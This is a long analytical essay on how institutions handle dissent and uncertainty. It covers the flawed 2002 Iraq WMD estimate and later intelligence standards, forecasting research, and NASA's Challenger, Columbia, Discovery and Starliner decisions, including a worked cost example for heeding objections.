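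Many readers never reached the details of the 90-page estimate, and INR's description of the African uranium reports as "highly dubious" was in an annex on page 84. Readers of the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), knew even less. Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words missing from it. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public version began "Iraq has continued". The public version mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that they included the government's nuclear experts.

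### Bad sources, shared assumptions and weak review

The worst source was an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The DIA circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Because they all came from one person, they could not corroborate one another. The foreign service did not let the CIA question him until 2004. By then, travel records had shown that he was not in Iraq when he claimed to have been at a weapons site. The DIA's collectors considered themselves "conduits" and left analysts to judge whether he was telling the truth. Analysts often could not tell whether several CIA reports came from the same person.

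Analysts accepted weak evidence partly because it fitted what they already believed. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, and analysts did not want to be fooled again. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army's experts called this a cover story and so treated evidence against the centrifuge theory as support for it. In 12 years, the agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his weapons. Satellites also took more than twice as many images of suspected weapons sites in 2002 as in 2001, and analysts who did not know this thought activity had increased when some of the apparent increase came from the extra images.

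One mistake could support another. The WMD Commission spoke to a chemical weapons analyst who had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons left. Curveball's reports of biological weapons changed the analyst's mind, because a country hiding those would probably hide chemical weapons too. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls a related problem "layering". Analysts thought a certain type of tanker truck might indicate chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they inferred that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, and then that it had recently made more. The estimate did not carry forward the doubts about the earlier steps. If each of three such steps is 80% likely to be right given the one before, the conclusion is only 51% likely.

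The agencies reviewed the estimate hurriedly. Senators asked for it on 9 September 2002, the agencies held one all-day meeting about the draft on 25 September, and their heads approved it on 1 October. Such work normally takes months. Nobody sent the draft to outside experts, and a senior official told the Senate committee that those experts would only have been an "amen chorus". The agencies had formal methods for challenging assumptions, such as red teams that argue the opposite case, but did not use them.

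More time would probably not have changed the estimate's main conclusions. Most of the analysts quoted in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* thought so, and the committee agreed. The official was probably also right that reviewers who shared the analysts' assumption would have endorsed it. But a slower review could have restored missing words such as "we assess that" and might have recorded more dissent. One INR analyst disagreed with the judgment that Iraq's drones were probably meant to deliver biological weapons but did not join the Air Force's objection, and blamed this on the speed of the process.

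Of the three causes, the shared assumption seems the most important. Better checks on sources would have exposed Curveball, but the error about the tubes did not depend on a false source. Anyone could measure the tubes, and the Department of Energy had done so. Careful analysts might still have thought that Iraq probably had some weapons, since Saddam had obstructed inspectors for years and many of his own generals believed it. The commission blames analysts for treating that hypothesis as established and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had, but not for forming it.

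### The 2004 act and Directive 203

In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. The head of the CIA had previously done this job while running the CIA. The act also required someone to be responsible for keeping finished intelligence objective and independent of politics, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office set out detailed rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it issued in 2007 and revised in 2015 and 2023.

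ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, contains five general standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine more specific standards of "tradecraft". Several of these address what went wrong in 2002:

| Problem in the 2002 estimate | What Directive 203 requires |
|---|---|
| Readers could not tell how much depended on Curveball | Describe the quality and credibility of sources |
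| Judgments appeared as facts | Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and explain uncertainty |
| Nobody considered that Iraq might have disarmed | Assess plausible alternatives |
| The wording "most agencies" hid incompatible reasons | Bring significant differences between agencies to readers' attention |

The directive also assigns probability ranges to words. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. This reduces noise between writers and readers, who might otherwise understand "likely" differently. However, two analysts whose estimates are 56% and 79% can still both write "likely".

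Agencies must regularly evaluate their reports against the standards, but these evaluations can also be noisy. In *Better Together*, Marcoci and colleagues (2019) had 15 people use a scoring guide based on the directive to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings had poor reliability even after training, but averages across several raters had good to excellent reliability. The team recommends at least three raters per report. Van Gelder (2019), discussing the scale that the director's office uses, also asks whether the method is efficient and how it treats expertise. A highly rated report can still be wrong, because an analyst can describe sources honestly and discuss alternatives but reach the wrong conclusion.

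### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysts can meet the requirement to consider alternatives by using a structured analytic technique, a fixed procedure for working through a problem. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed and described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It is meant to stop analysts from picking a favourite explanation and collecting support for it.

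Heuer's procedure has eight steps. Analysts (1) list all the plausible hypotheses and (2) list the important evidence and arguments. They (3) make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark whether the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis. For the tubes, part of the table might have looked like this:

| Evidence | Tubes are for centrifuges | Tubes are for rockets |
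|---|---|---|
| The tubes are of high-strength aluminium | Consistent | Consistent |
| Iraq says they are for rockets | Consistent (a cover story) | Consistent |
| They have the dimensions of a known Iraqi rocket | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Iraq took little care to hide the purchase | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Iraq demanded unusually exact manufacturing | Consistent | Inconsistent |

They then (4) reconsider the hypotheses and remove evidence that does not help distinguish them, here the first two rows. Next they (5) try to disprove each hypothesis, favouring the one with the least evidence against it, and (6) check how far the result depends on a few items. Engineers at the Department of Energy, for instance, pointed out that inexperienced designers often demand needless precision when they copy equipment, which weakens the last row. Finally, analysts (7) report how likely all the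 hypotheses are, not just the leading one, and (8) name future events that would change their minds.

The table makes the rocket theory look strong only because it includes the row about dimensions, a fact the Army's analysts did not know. Counting inconsistencies also ignores how strong each one is. Suppose the dimensions were certain to match if the tubes were for rockets and had a 5% chance of matching otherwise, while the exact manufacturing was twice as likely if they were for centrifuges. Each hypothesis would have one inconsistency, but together the two facts would multiply the odds in favour of rockets by ten.

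Experiments have found little or no benefit from the technique. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 intelligence analysts to estimate how likely a person with certain characteristics was to belong to each of four invented tribes. The correct probabilities could be calculated. The half who had just been trained in the technique, and used it, were better at judging which information was useful, but their estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained half.

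Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined analysts' written work on such a task in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. Trained analysts skipped some steps, and the evidence that the technique reduced their tendency to favour one hypothesis was mixed. In a later experiment, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 participants less reliable evidence and found no advantage over using no technique.

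Combining the analysts' answers helped much more. Many had given probabilities that did not add up to 100%. If an analyst gives four tribes 50%, 30%, 25% and 15%, the total is 120%, and subtracting five points from each brings it to 100%. Correcting the answers in roughly this way and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

The technique might help people notice missing hypotheses, but these experiments give no evidence that it does. The researchers supplied the four tribes, so participants could not make the agencies' mistake of leaving out the right hypothesis, which was that Iraq had disarmed. Averaging would not have corrected that mistake, since nearly all the analysts shared it.

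### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, sponsored tournaments to find better ways to forecast world events. Teams of researchers recruited volunteers and asked them hundreds of questions, such as whether a leader would lose office before a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, won.

The project scored forecasts by their squared error. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the error is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. If the event does not happen, the error is 0.7 and its square is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily.

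The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that probability training and teamwork both improved accuracy. The training, which took less than an hour, taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Chang and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that it improved scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

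The forecasting teams succeeded, although discussion did not make the grant panels described earlier more reliable. Team members exchanged facts and arguments online, but they did not have to agree on one answer. Each member gave their own probabilities and could update them as news came in. They also learned their scores, whereas grant reviewers rarely find out whether they were right.

The project also put the most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams, where they did even better. The researchers chose them for their results instead of assigning them at random, so it is harder to tell how much of their success came from talent and how much from working together.

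### Splitting accuracy into bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used the tournament data to ask why the forecasts had improved. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, they imagine that many signals together determine whether an event happens. If the signals add up to more than zero, it happens. A forecaster detects only some of them, and may also respond to irrelevant ones. The forecaster's reading of the situation is

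*z* = *m* + *i* + *b* + *e*

where *m* is the starting point set by how common such events are, *i* is the information the forecaster has picked up, *b* is bias and *e* is noise. The forecaster takes the reading at face value and turns it into a probability, allowing for the signals nobody has told them about.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening (*m* = 0) and a forecaster can detect signals that account for half of the uncertainty. If those signals add up to 0.5, the right forecast with no bias or noise is 76%. A bias of 0.2 raises it to 84%. Without that bias, overreacting to a misleading news story worth −0.4 lowers the forecast from 76% to 56%.

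Researchers cannot observe bias, information and noise directly, so they estimate them from many forecasts and outcomes. If forecasters predict events more often than the events happen, the excess counts as bias in the model. Variation in forecasts that tracks the outcomes counts as information, and the remaining variation counts as noise. Satopää and colleagues found that roughly half of the improvement from training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters came from less noise, with about a quarter each from less bias and more information.

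"Noise" has a broader meaning here than in a noise audit. A forecaster who always overestimates a certain government's hostility will give probabilities that are too high for "Will it test a missile?" and too low for "Will it sign the treaty?" Across many questions these errors may cancel, and the model then counts them as noise rather than bias, even though the forecaster would keep making them. A whole agency could share these errors. Some of the half that the model attributes to noise may therefore be what an intelligence manager would call bias. The estimates also depend on the model's assumption that the signals follow bell curves.

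The tournament questions also needed clear answers, usually within about a year. Policymakers often ask broader questions, such as what a government wants or how a war would change a region. The answers may take decades to emerge, and historians may still dispute them. The volunteers also answered many questions and learned from their scores, while an analyst may work on only one or two major decisions in a career.

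But some strategic judgments can be scored. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them quite accurate and, if anything, too cautious. The question about Iraq's aluminium tubes was also narrower than most strategic questions, and forecasters rewarded for accuracy would have had good reason to look up the size of the rocket.

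### Unwelcome conclusions in 2025 and 2026

None of these methods helps much if analysts suffer for reaching conclusions their superiors consider wrong. Neither inquiry into the Iraq estimate found that politicians had pressured analysts to change their judgments. But after the invasion, a CIA analyst who argued that Curveball had lied was "read the riot act" and had to leave the unit. A colleague who wanted to reassess Iraq's chemical weapons also had to leave. In a 2004 survey, 23% of the CIA's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones.

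Under Directive 203, analysts can now complain to an ombuds in the director's office, who can counsel them, arbitrate and open inquiries into political pressure. Analysts at other agencies must normally use their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds reports to one of the director's deputies, and the directive mentions no power to reverse a dismissal.

In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, concluded that Venezuela's government was not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. This undercut the Trump administration's legal argument for deporting alleged members. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, later fired the council's acting chair, Michael Collins. Her office said the dismissal was part of an effort to end the politicisation of intelligence. The council had kept its conclusion, and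 the standards may have helped it do so, but they did not prevent Collins's dismissal.

Gabbard maintained that the real abuses came earlier. In July 2025 she accused the Obama administration of a "treasonous conspiracy" over the assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. She also released documents in which a former deputy national intelligence officer said, "I was pressured to alter my views", according to The Washington Times (2025). In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), her office, ODNI, accused a former inspector general and others of manufacturing the case behind Trump's 2019 impeachment.

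Critics think Gabbard broke the rules she claimed to defend. An opinion article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) argues that her accusations contradicted every core principle of Directive 203. The Contrarian's *A Farewell Letter to Tulsi Gabbard* points to a review of the Russia assessment that found procedural flaws but called much of its tradecraft "robust and consistent". *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and lost security clearances are teaching analysts to stay silent. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) describes a wider decline in the rigour and neutrality of the director's office.

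*CIA Concerns* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) discusses a survey in which CIA analysts worried that political influence was compromising their objectivity. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) cites eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, who said that the sharing of intelligence with Congress and across the government had slowed and sometimes stopped. If so, people who might question an assessment will sometimes not see it.

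The two sides disagree about who applied the pressure, but neither account gives much reason to trust the directive to protect against it. The directive had been in force for nine years when, by Gabbard's account, managers pressured the analyst in the Russia case, and it was still in force when she fired Collins.

It is harder to say whether the assessments themselves have become worse. Much of the evidence comes from political opponents, anonymous officials or officials defending their own record, and a survey can measure fear without showing that anyone changed a judgment. An independent reviewer with access to classified files could compare drafts with published versions and score forecasts from different years, but would still miss assessments that analysts decided not to write.

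## Dissent before launches at NASA

In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, doubted that *Challenger* was safe to launch. On the evening before the launch, they advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. Their advice stood for about two hours before Thiokol's managers reversed it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

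### The teleconference

Each booster was a stack of segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. At ignition, the pressure bent the joint and gas pushed the first ring into the gap. If the first ring sealed late, the second had to seal a joint that was still opening. Thiokol's tests suggested that the second ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds, would be less reliable after that, and had only a slight chance of sealing after 330. Cold rubber is stiff and moves slowly, so on a cold morning the second ring might no longer be able to seal by the time it was needed.

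The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and black soot had blown past the first ring in both boosters. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA by telephone that evening that it should not launch with the rings below 53°F.

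NASA's booster managers, at its Marshall centre in Alabama, disliked this advice. George Hardy said he was "appalled", though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, replied that the cold flight had much more soot, but when asked to quantify the danger, he said he could not.

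Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, explained the problem again with a sketch and photographs, then stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, asked Lund to put on his "management hat", and four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. But the cold stiffened both rings, so the second was a poor backup for the first. NASA had listed the seal since 1982 as a part without a backup.

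When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, and that this time "the roles kind of switched". The engineers had to prove that the seal would fail. They couldn't have done so even with perfect knowledge, as the physicist Richard Feynman showed when he questioned Boisjoly. Five of the joints held the next morning, so a claim that cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

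The objection also failed to reach senior enough managers. At about 11.30 pm Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager two levels above him, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea. He did not mention the O-rings, because he regarded that question as settled. Aldrich, his superior and the launch director did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The launch director told the inquiry that he would have waited if he had known. He said this with hindsight, but it is probably true.

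### The flights left out of the comparison

NASA and Thiokol's managers looked for a link with temperature only among the flights on which heat or soot had reached the O-rings. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 0 |
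| 66°F (19°C) or above | 3 | 17 |

The first column alone, with four cold flights and three warm ones, suggests no link between temperature and damage. Adding the second column shows that damage occurred on every cold flight and on 15% of the warm ones. If temperature made no difference, all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. The investigators chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data, so that figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence. The table also can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster was at 26°F, because all 24 flights had returned safely and the forecast was 27 degrees below the lowest temperature in the record.

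Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed Thiokol's engineers for failing to show clearly the evidence they had. *Representation and Misrepresentation* replies that Tufte judged them without being sure of the facts. The engineers had about six hours between discussing the forecast and presenting their charts, and Boisjoly had been trying since October to get measurements of how rubber behaves when cold. The people demanding better data could also have asked for data on the undamaged flights.

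### Broken rules or followed rules?

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer, and that Marshall's managers tended not to report serious problems outside the center. It was also disturbed that Mulloy had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint", a formal flag NASA placed on the boosters in 1985 because of O-ring damage.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed the rules, although she too had expected to find violations. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes her search through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. A launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, also appeared in the paperwork for other shuttle parts, because NASA required engineers to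 state which remaining risks they accepted.

Vaughan calls what happened the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal. The designers had expected no O-ring damage. When some appeared, engineers analysed it, judged it tolerable and set a limit. A safe flight then became a precedent for accepting the next case. At one stage they expected at most 0.090 inches of erosion and believed that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. After later tests, they raised the limit to 0.125 inches. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had helped to write these assessments. Reviewers at higher levels seldom questioned them, because a day of argument at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

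A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each launch had a 4% chance of destroying the shuttle, NASA would still have a 38% chance of completing 24 launches without a loss.

Vaughan also found that, of the 15 working engineers who took part in the teleconference, investigators had called as witnesses only the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room in Utah had spoken in favour of launching, but others were listening in Alabama and Florida. He complained, "You make us sound like puppets," when he read Vaughan's manuscript.

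He had a point about the evening before the launch, because no rule obliged Mulloy to leave the O-rings out of his call to Aldrich, or Thiokol's managers to exclude the engineers from the decision. Vaughan explains very well why sensible people had kept flying with damaged seals until then. The theory that managers were reckless doesn't explain it, because NASA often delayed launches and the same booster engineers had once held one up for two months. The two explanations also call for different remedies. An agency can discipline people who break rules, but if people follow rules that have come to allow the danger, it needs someone outside the programme to ask why the damage is there at all.

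### Columbia's wing

NASA redesigned the joint after 1986, but insulating foam kept falling off the shuttle's fuel tank. The design rules allowed no debris, yet engineers had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles after *Columbia*'s first flight in 1981, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB). During the *Challenger* inquiry, Aldrich cited the handling of foam as an example of how well the programme managed risk.

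On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off, a piece of foam about two feet long hit its left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA case study (2011). Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not see the damage. Spaceflight Now recounts that they or their managers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, which military equipment might have supplied. It also reports that the investigation board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Four days into the flight, the engineer Rodney Rocha asked by e-mail whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, nobody answered. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

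The manager running the mission asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, and she stopped the request when nobody claimed one. *Columbia*'s engineers needed evidence of damage to justify the pictures, but they needed the pictures to get that evidence. Thiokol's engineers had also faced a standard of proof they could not meet.

Furniss reports that the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress it was unknown whether pictures would have changed the outcome. A study for the board later concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew, at considerable risk, if NASA had discovered the damage early. Refusing the pictures was a poor decision either way, because getting them would have taken few resources and the managers did not know what the pictures would show.

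### Separate engineers and a written route for dissent

NASA made three changes that bear on dissent. Under the first, called technical authority, certain engineers and safety officers in each programme answer to their own chiefs at headquarters instead of to the programme manager. The programme needs their consent for an exception to a technical requirement. The board had also wanted their money to come from outside the programme, so that nobody responsible for the schedule could waive a safety rule.

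NASA founded its Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. Its specialists run their own tests and analyses on problems that other teams are working on. An engineer in Roger Boisjoly's position before the Challenger launch, worried but short of data, could ask the center to test how the O-ring rubber behaves in the cold.

The third was a formal procedure for dissent. Under NASA's management rules, someone who disagrees with a decision may accept it or object formally and ask for a higher review. If they object, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator, who heads the agency. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, such a document would have reached Aldrich.

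NASA's dissent procedure helps objections reach the most senior decision-maker. It can't make anyone raise an objection, and the decision-maker may still reject one.

### Discovery, 2006

NASA resumed shuttle flights in July 2005, although an independent task group judged that the agency had met the intent of only 12 of the board's 15 pre-flight recommendations, according to BTW Media. *Discovery*'s tank then shed another large piece of foam, and NASA grounded the fleet again.

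By June 2006 engineers had removed the part of the shuttle's fuel tank that had shed foam, but not the "ice-frost ramps", smaller pieces of foam that cover brackets on the tank. In its own risk assessment, NASA rated a catastrophic loss of this foam as probable over the life of the programme. At the final review, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go". The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that NASA should test one large change to the tank at a time, and that waiting would tighten the schedule for later flights. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the space station until another shuttle fetched them. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because they thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and returned safely.

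This procedure was far better than the one in 1986. Griffin heard the objections directly from the dissenters, knew their reasons and gave his own reasons in public. The dissenters had also separated the risk to the shuttle from the risk to the crew, which a simple count of votes would have hidden.

The safe landing is almost no evidence of who was right. If Griffin put the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 100 and his critics put it at 1 in 20, he would expect a safe flight 99% of the time and they would expect one 95% of the time. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before the flight should give Griffin's a 51% chance after the landing. A disaster would have been stronger evidence for the critics, but it could have happened even if Griffin's estimate was correct. *Challenger*'s managers would have made the same mistakes if the seal had held, and probably nobody would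 have investigated them.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024. As it approached, five thrusters failed, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts should return in Starliner. NASA brought it back empty in September, and Wilmore and Williams came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

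In February 2026, NASA published its investigation into the failure of Boeing's Starliner capsule. The investigators interviewed 66 people. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some of them felt they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Others described yelling in meetings. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators' finding that the leaders of NASA's commercial crew programme seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone, which led to "organizational silence". One person recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother?"

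Thirty-eight years after *Challenger*, the burden of proof had shifted again, even though NASA now had technical authorities and a dissent procedure. The technical authorities felt ignored too. But the investigators also say that intervention through NASA's governance led to more data analysis before the decision about the crew. In 1986 Aldrich and his superior did not hear of Thiokol's objection before the launch, so they could not ask for more analysis. The separate chain of command seems to have worked as a last resort, though it did not make people willing to speak in the ordinary meetings.

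It worked less well before the launch. Both earlier test flights, in 2019 and 2022, had thruster failures. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator since December 2025, said that the investigations of those flights often stopped short of the real cause or accepted a fault as unexplained, much as Vaughan describes with the O-rings. NASA now admits that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influenced engineering decisions. SpaceQ (2026) also lists selective data sharing between NASA and Boeing as an obstacle, since an engineer who is independent of the programme can't check much without the contractor's data.

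The interviews have limits. People spoke after they knew which side had prevailed, and the programme's own staff said they had felt overwhelmed by outside advice. As the new administrator, Isaacman also had an incentive to criticise the previous leadership, but SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) shows that the investigators had finished their report before he took office.

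NASA's decision to return Starliner without its crew was sound given what it knew, and would have been sound even if every thruster had worked on the way down. The capsule landed safely, but the dissenters had not raised a false alarm. Another thruster failed during the descent, leaving only one that could control the capsule in one direction. If that one had also failed with people aboard, they would have died.

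### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

An organisation can also appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured plan regardless of their own opinion. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Charles Schwenk found that people who received a devil's advocate's critique tended to make better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. A more elaborate method, in which a second side defends a complete counter-plan, had no clear advantage over the expert's recommendation alone.

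Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared assigned and sincere dissent in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups discussed a problem with a member who either truly disagreed with the majority or had been told to play the part. Sincere dissent led the others to produce more ideas, and more original ones, than assigned dissent did, even when the devil's advocate was known to hold the assigned opinion. Perhaps people search harder for answers when they believe that a dissenter is sincere and is taking a risk by speaking.

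Unlike the people in a launch review, the members of these groups were mostly strangers with an invented problem and no careers at stake, and none worked for a company that relied on another member as a customer. Nemeth and her colleagues measured the ideas that groups produced, whereas a launch manager needs a correct answer to one question. *Challenger* also had sincere dissenters, with photographs as evidence, and their managers still overruled them. The experiments therefore give little guidance on how to protect a dissenter from a superior who wants to launch.

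Appointed critics are more useful earlier, in the years before a launch like Challenger's. Between 1981 and 1985 nearly everyone agreed that the O-ring damage was acceptable, so there was little sincere dissent to protect. An appointed critic could have asked at every review why the seals were eroding when they were not supposed to erode at all. The critic might have produced fewer original ideas than a sincere dissenter, but would at least have been present at the reviews.

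### What a false alarm costs

Most objections to a launch will be wrong, and managers who remember the wrong ones may stop listening. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 launches have a fatal flaw. Engineers object to eight of those ten and to a fifth of the 990 sound ones, 206 objections in all, so 96% of their objections are false alarms. Let each delay cost $10 million and fix any flaw, and let the loss of a crew and vehicle count as $5 billion:

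| What managers do | Delays | Losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every objection | 0 | 10 | $50.0 billion |
| Heed every objection | 206 | 2 | $12.1 billion |
| Heed every objection, but half the objectors stay silent | 103 | 6 | $31.0 billion |
| Heed only objectors who can prove a flaw (one in eight of those who are right) | 1 | 9 | $45.0 billion |

Discouraging half the objections saves about $1 billion in delays but costs $20 billion in losses. At these costs, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 500, so evidence that falls far short of proof can justify one.

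Whether to delay a launch over an objection depends on what the delay involves. On the afternoon before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or later the next day, which would have cost little. Scolese and O'Connor's objection in 2006 concerned the design of the tank, which a change in the weather would not have fixed. If every objection in the example led to a redesign costing $1 billion, heeding all 206 would cost $216 billion, over four times as much as ignoring them. When heeding objections is that expensive, a manager has to judge which ones to act on, and needs to know how likely the engineers think a disaster is, as well as whether they object.
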